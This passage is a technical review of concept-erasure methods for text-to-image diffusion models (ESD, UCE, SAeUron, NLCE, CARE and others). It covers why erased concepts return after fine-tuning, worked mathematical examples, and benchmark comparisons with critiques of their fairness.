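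An erased concept returns less when the new training is brief and unrelated to it. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased "gun" from a model and then taught it a particular dog from four photographs. After erasure with ESD, guns appeared in 2% of the test images. Training on the dog raised this to 24% with DreamBooth, a common way of teaching a model a new subject, but only to 6% with LoRA and 10% with Custom Diffusion, which are lighter methods. With UCE, the share rose from 8% to between 10% and 14%.

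### Why harmless training undoes an erasure

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a proof for a much simpler model, whose noise prediction is a matrix times the noisy image, $Wx_t$. They represent a successful erasure by setting $W$ to zero along the concept's directions. They derive a lower bound on how strongly fine-tuning pushes $W$ back along those directions, and conclude that the concept must return to some degree whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap with those directions.

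Working through a single direction casts doubt on this explanation. The prediction is then $w x_t$, and the slope of the loss at $w = 0$ is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[(0 - \epsilon)\,x_t] = -2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

This is the same for any fine-tuning images, so overlap plays no role. A weight of zero is also an odd way to represent erasure, because the model then predicts no noise along that direction and the sampler removes none of the random variation there. If the fine-tuning images contain nothing of the concept, training moves $w$ to $1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, where the model predicts the noise exactly and the sampler removes all the random variation along that direction. Training on such images would therefore complete the erasure in this model, which is the opposite of what happened in the experiments.

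A better explanation is the gradient overlap that also causes damage to neighbouring concepts. In the earlier two-weight example, the gradients were $(2, 1)$ for "horse" and $(1.5, 1)$ for "donkey", and a step that lowered the horse prediction by 0.1 also lowered the donkey prediction by 0.08. If someone then fine-tunes the model on donkeys until the donkey prediction recovers that 0.08, the horse prediction rises by $4/3.25 \approx 1.23$ times as much, regaining about 0.098 of the 0.1 it lost. Fine-tuning on castles, whose gradient is perpendicular to the one for "horse", would not restore any of the horse prediction.

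On this account, spillover and return have the same cause. If erasing one celebrity also harms others, later training on celebrities repairs that harm and brings the target back too. This explanation fits the near-total return in *Unstable Unlearning*, where the new pictures were of the same kind as the target, and the smaller return of guns after training on a dog. It may also explain part of UCE's stability, since UCE did much less damage than ESD to nearby words in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark. Nobody has tested the link directly, and the experiments also differ in the number of pictures and the length of training. The return of earlier targets during successive erasures may be related, though there the later training suppresses other concepts instead of repairing them.

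Li and colleagues look for the cause in the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They argue that an erasure shouldn't rely on altering the heads that hardly change during fine-tuning. Their method uses ESD's negative-guidance target and pictures of the concept, but freezes the 30 most stable heads. After DreamBooth training, guns returned in 6% of images with this method and in 34% when no heads were frozen.

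However, freezing 30 heads at random also gave 4%, as did freezing the 30 least stable ones. Freezing some heads evidently helped, but on this measure it made no difference which heads were frozen. The stable heads did better on a test with adversarial prompts, but most of that advantage existed before the fine-tuning.

### The claim that erasure can't be circumvented

In the abstract of the 2023 ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues state that the method removes concepts permanently, so that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that users with the weights can't easily circumvent the erasure. They also describe the edited weights as safe to distribute.

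The claim is fair as a comparison with a safety filter or Safe Latent Diffusion's guidance, because ESD has no separate part that a user can switch off. But anyone with the weights can also train the model further, and the fine-tuning experiments show that this can undo the erasure unintentionally. "Permanently" is therefore wrong, and even the cautious version of the claim is too strong for a model that other people will fine-tune.

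Lu and colleagues classify both ESD-x and ESD-u as methods that make the model avoid a concept rather than remove it. Two of the ESD paper's four authors, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, later worked on this study.

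## Comparison with methods that act on internal representations

Unlike ESD and Selective Amnesia, some methods set targets inside the network. One kind uses a formula to rewrite the cross-attention weights, and another finds the internal features tied to a concept and suppresses them. Papers on both kinds use ESD as a baseline. ESD does badly in the most widely repeated comparison, partly because of how researchers ran it.

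### Rewriting the attention weights with a formula

Three of ESD's four authors also worked on UCE, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced later the same year. It edits the matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a word's text vector into a key and a value. The user lists the concepts to erase, $E$, and gives each one a destination concept, such as "art" for a painter or an empty prompt for nudity. The user can also list concepts to preserve, $P$. If $c_i$ is the text vector of an erased concept and $c_i^*$ that of its destination, the new matrix $W$ minimises

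$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i - W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\|^2$$

The first sum makes the layer respond to "Kelly McKernan" as it used to respond to "art". The second keeps its response to each preserved concept the same. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{P} W_{\text{old}}\,c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

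The UCE edit needs no images and takes less than a minute. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline partly because it works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

The inverse in UCE's formula exists only if the listed text vectors span the whole space, and a single target with an empty preserve list can't span it. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which proposes a sparse version of the edit, restates UCE with a third term that guarantees that the inverse exists and helps preserve other concepts.

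A small example shows what the preserve list does. Suppose text vectors have two entries, with $(1, 0)$ for Van Gogh, $(0.8, 0.6)$ for Monet and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for Cézanne. One row of the old matrix is $(1, 0)$, so its outputs for the three painters are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The edit must bring Van Gogh's output to 0, and the smallest change that does this turns the row into $(0, 0)$, which also reduces the other two outputs to 0. With Monet on the preserve list, the row becomes $(0, 1.33)$. Monet's output stays at 0.8, but Cézanne's rises from 0.6 to 1.07. Unlisted concepts have no direct protection, as with the retain lists of behaviour-only methods.

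On the ten Imagenette objects, UCE did better than ESD-u even without a preserve list. Average accuracy on the erased class fell to 2.6%, while accuracy on the other nine classes was 79.8%, slightly above the original model's. Accuracy on church, ESD's worst failure, fell to 8.4%. UCE was weaker on nudity, which it reduced by 49% on the I2P prompts, compared with 64% for ESD-u. It also degraded the model when it erased too many concepts at once. The CLIP score on COCO captions was 31.3 for the original model, 30.1 after UCE erased 100 artists and 21.1 after it erased 500, although each test preserved the remaining artists on a list of 1,000.

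### Finding and suppressing features

SAeUron leaves the weights alone and edits the network's activity while it generates an image. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, remove an object as follows:

1. Generate images from 81,600 prompts that cover the objects and styles of UnlearnCanvas. At each of 50 denoising steps, record the output of one cross-attention block. The output is a 16 × 16 grid with a vector $x$ of 1,280 numbers at each position.
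2. Train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these vectors. Its encoder computes $z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))$, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder computes $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the vector.
3. Score every feature for the target. The score is the feature's share of all feature activity on images of the target, minus its share on other images. Select the features with the highest scores, about two per object on average.
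4. During generation, check the selected features at each position. Where one exceeds its usual level, multiply it by its average on target images and by a negative number $\gamma$. Then decode the result and pass it to the next block.

Suppose a dog feature has an activation of 2 at some position and averages 1.5 on pictures of dogs. With $\gamma = -1$, SAeUron changes the activation to $2 \times 1.5 \times (-1) = -3$, which moves the vector by $-5$ times the feature's direction. Setting the activation to zero would move it by only $-2$ times that direction. The overshoot resembles ESD's negative guidance, but SAeUron applies it only where the feature is active, so an image without a dog should change little.

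The autoencoder slows generation by about 10%. Like a safety filter, it is also easy to remove, since detaching it restores the original model exactly, as *SAEmnesia* points out.

SAeUron's autoencoder learns without labels, so a concept can end up spread over several features. SAEmnesia instead uses the words in the prompts as labels. It assigns one feature to each concept and adds a loss that trains this feature to activate when the concept is present. Erasing a concept then means changing a single feature, which cuts the search for good settings by 97%.

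Tian and colleagues apply the idea to the text encoder. They suppress only the features that a list of normal concepts doesn't activate, since "nudity" and "person", for example, share features related to the human body. They edit a text vector only if their autoencoder reconstructs it well, which they take as a sign that the vector contains a target concept.

### Detection works better than steering

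Pushing a feature far below zero can produce activations that the rest of the network never received in training. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues measured this for SAeUron in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026). At the median strength across objects, 27.6% of the values in the edited vectors fell outside the original distribution. A vision-language model detected artefacts, such as grey blobs, in 57% of SAeUron's images and 50% of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2% when nothing was erased. Weaker steering caused fewer artefacts but left the object in the picture.

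An alternative, patch embedding replacement (PER), uses the autoencoder only to find the target. Wherever a selected feature exceeds its usual level, PER replaces the vector at that position and those at neighbouring positions with vectors from elsewhere in the same grid. For example, it replaces a horse in a field with more of the field. Every replacement vector comes from the network's own activity, although the new arrangement may still be unusual. PER also doesn't require tuning a steering strength.

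With PER, the share of images with artefacts fell from 57% to 16% for SAeUron and from 50% to 16% for SAEmnesia. On a smaller set of images, human annotators found artefacts in 91% of SAEmnesia's images before PER and 10% after. But artefacts on dogs barely declined, from 57% to 53%. On the newer SDXL Turbo, PER made the images cleaner but removed only 14% of the target objects, about as few as steering did. The autoencoder for SDXL Turbo was not trained with the target concepts in mind, so better detection may require one that is.

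### Shielding the neighbours: NLCE and CARE

A feature or direction that represents a concept usually also encodes information used to generate neighbouring concepts. Two methods from 2026 try to separate this shared information from what is specific to the concept, without training the image generator.

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced NLCE. It first looks through a large pool of candidates, such as Wikipedia titles, for concrete, well-known concepts that resemble the target. It then works in three stages:

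1. **Edit the keys and values.** NLCE multiplies the key and value matrices by $I - \beta P_F + \gamma P_N P_F$. Here $P_F$ extracts the part of a vector that lies along the target's directions, and $P_N$ extracts the part that lies along the neighbours' directions. The edit subtracts the target part, then gives back whatever portion of it the neighbours share.
2. **Find what remains.** At each denoising step, a trial run through the network shows which parts of the image still attend to words related to the target. NLCE reduces attention to those words there.
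3. **Clear it.** Where that attention exceeds a threshold, NLCE sets the network's internal activity to zero.

The later stages are necessary because the first one can't fully remove a target that overlaps with its neighbours. For example, with one target direction $(1, 0)$, one neighbour direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the edit turns the target into $(0.64, 0.48)$. This is 0.8 times the neighbour and still has 64% of the original component along the target direction.

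Shi and colleagues tested two flowers and two dog breeds as targets on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows percentages averaged over the four targets.

| Method | Target still recognised | Other flowers or breeds recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 12.0 | 62.4 |
| ESD-u | 15.0 | 54.8 |
| UCE | 9.0 | 56.4 |
| NLCE | 7.0 | 80.3 |

NLCE preserved neighbouring concepts better than ESD-x, by 18 points. It removed targets less consistently than the average suggests, leaving the Chesapeake Bay retriever recognisable in 16% of images. The scores for individual targets differ by multiples of four points, as they would with 25 images each, so small differences between these scores mean little.

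CARE, from Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, changes the direction of the erasure. It builds on AdaVD, a method that takes a word's value vector $v$ and removes the part that points along the target's value vector $t$. CARE also records the value vectors of a few concepts to keep, called anchors, and stacks $M$ of them in a matrix $B$. It then removes the part of $v$ that points along

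$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^\top B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

The inverse shrinks directions in which the anchors are strong. Suppose the first entry of each vector represents faces in general and the second represents one actor. Let the actor be $t = (1, 1)$, another person be $v = (1, 0)$, and the only anchor be $(2, 0)$. AdaVD's formula turns the other person into $(0.5, -0.5)$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, CARE's direction is $(0.22, 2)$, and the other person becomes $(0.99, -0.11)$, almost unchanged. The actor becomes $(0.88, -0.10)$, a face that has lost what made it his. (Both methods also have a gate that weakens the edit for words unlike the target, which this example leaves out.)

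When CARE erased Bruce Lee, the CLIP score for his name fell to 18.4, compared with 20.7 for AdaVD and 30.8 for the original model. CARE also changed images of Tom Cruise less than AdaVD did, with an FID of 5.9 instead of 13.1. It was less effective at erasing several characters at once. When Snoopy and Mickey Mouse were erased together, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6 with CARE and 19.9 with AdaVD.

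Upman and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as a continuous control over the balance between erasure and preservation, but its effect looks abrupt in their results for Bruce Lee. The CLIP score fell from 30.0 at $\gamma = 0.1$, with almost no erasure, to 17.2 at $\gamma = 0.2$.

The choice of anchors also mattered. Anchors closely related to Bruce Lee gave the worst results on both erasure and preservation, because protecting them also protected much of what identified him. Similarly, in EraseBench, cats returned as more tigers and panthers were added to the retain list. NLCE deliberately uses close neighbours, so it may face the same problem, which could be another reason for its later clean-up stages.

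### Object erasure on UnlearnCanvas

In June 2026, Cassano and colleagues tabulated results for object erasure on UnlearnCanvas. The best result came from combining PER with G-SAE, a sparse autoencoder that uses labels and was originally designed for language models. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the average of the other three.

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retention | Cross-domain retention | Average |
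|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 56.1 |
| ESD | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 64.1 |
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| G-SAE with PER | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.3 |

SalUn sets a training target only for noise predictions, yet its average is 12 points above SAeUron's and higher than five of the table's six results for sparse autoencoders. UCE sets a target for internal representations and comes last. Having such a target therefore doesn't predict how well a method retains other concepts. ESD's low retention is a weakness of ESD as Zhang and colleagues ran it, and the table is not evidence that every behaviour-only method shares it.

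SalUn's score also has limits, because the images it is given to preserve can cover nearly everything this small benchmark measures but not everything ordinary Stable Diffusion can draw. In ordinary Stable Diffusion, SalUn damaged even pictures of single harmless objects.

The one-point gap between SalUn and the best method is too small to show which is better. SAeUron's average changed by more than that, from 83.7 in the first version of its paper to 82.3 in the June table. G-SAE with PER removes more objects, while SalUn keeps more of the styles. The averages also don't measure image quality. The vision-language model still detected artefacts in 22.5% of the best method's images, and Cassano and colleagues report no such figure for SalUn or ESD.

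The average is a questionable summary because retention counts for two thirds of it, so the three separate scores are far more informative than the ranking. An unedited model would score about 0% on removal and nearly 100% on both kinds of retention, for an average close to 67%, which is higher than the averages of both ESD and UCE. SuppressEOT, a method that edits the encoded prompt, averages 67.2% even though it removes only 23% of the targets.

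### Why UCE's scores conflict

UCE is among the worst methods at retention on UnlearnCanvas but the best on EraseBench. The next table compares UCE and ESD, in percentages, on four tests of object erasure. The labels give the ESD version where the source specifies it.

| Test | Target still recognised: UCE | ESD | Other concepts recognised: UCE | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ESD-u) | 2.6 | 12.6 | 79.8 | 63.2 |
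| EraseBench, similar objects | 41.8 | 24.5 | 82.7 | 65.9 |
| Flowers and dog breeds (ESD-x) | 9.0 | 12.0 | 56.4 | 62.4 |
| UnlearnCanvas (ESD-x) | 5.7 | 7.9 | 39.4 | 55.8 |

UCE preserves more than ESD in the first two tests and less in the last two. Weaker removal explains part of its success on EraseBench, where the erased object was still recognisable in 42% of its images. But it can't explain the results for artists, where *Erasing More Than Intended?* reports that UCE preserved 61.0% of the similar artists, compared with 40.3% for ESD, and was better at removing paraphrases of the target. UCE removed the named artist only slightly less well, with 21.1% of images still recognisable, compared with 15.1% for ESD.

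The choice of destination concept is a more promising explanation. EraseBench mapped each target to an empty prompt. On UnlearnCanvas, Zhang and colleagues mapped each object to the next one in alphabetical order, so bears might become birds. No user would choose a destination this way, and an arbitrary destination may require a larger change to the weights than a sensible one would.

The benchmark's uniform prompts may make this worse. Zhang and colleagues gave UCE a destination prompt in the same form as the test prompts, "An image of" followed by an object. The text vectors of such similar prompts are likely to resemble one another, so a linear edit to one affects the rest. They also don't mention a preserve list in their settings, although UCE did well without one on Imagenette.

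The benchmark's test model was fine-tuned for 20,000 steps, which may also have made its output sensitive to small differences between nearly identical prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because UCE also preserved less than ESD-x in the test on flowers and dog breeds, which used the ordinary version 1.4. The other classes in that test are all closely related to the target, so they may be harder to protect. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

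### Is ESD a fair baseline?

The ESD figures in the June 2026 table and the SAeUron paper are identical to the 2024 UnlearnCanvas figures to two decimal places, so newer methods have been compared with a single set of ESD runs for two years. Those runs used ESD-x at its published settings, even for objects. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues tuned SalUn, and Cywiński and Deja tuned two SAeUron settings separately for each erased object.

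The methods also used different information. ESD used the name of the target, SalUn used images of concepts to keep, and SAeUron's autoencoder trained on prompts that named every object in the test. Cywiński and Deja found that SAeUron could remove some concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data, but less accurately, and a comparison on a fixed list of known concepts doesn't measure this drop in accuracy.

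Copying old results is common elsewhere too. Upman and colleagues took all their baseline results from the AdaVD paper, and they give no erasure scores for ESD. Even new runs of ESD can disagree. The original paper reported that ESD-u reduced nudity on I2P by 83%, while the UCE paper, which shares some of its authors, reported 64%.

Still, ESD also lost many neighbouring concepts in EraseBench, EMMA and the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, which all used ordinary versions of Stable Diffusion, so its poor retention isn't only an artefact of one benchmark. It is uncertain how much ESD forgets, and how much of that better settings or a list of concepts to keep would prevent. Adding such a list to ESD's training loss did help in CRCE's tests.

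A fair comparison would give every method the same starting model, the same information about what to keep, and the same number of tuning runs on concepts that don't appear in the final test. Methods that need a replacement concept would all use the same one. Each method's strength would need adjusting until all of them removed the target equally well, say in 90% of images, before measuring retention. Otherwise, a method could seem to retain more only because it had erased less. The comparison would also need prompts of varied form and a check for artefacts.

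The comparisons above can rank complete methods, but they can't show how much an internal target contributes. Measuring that would require training two copies of one model on the same images and updating the same weights in each, with a loss on features for one copy and a loss on noise predictions for the other.
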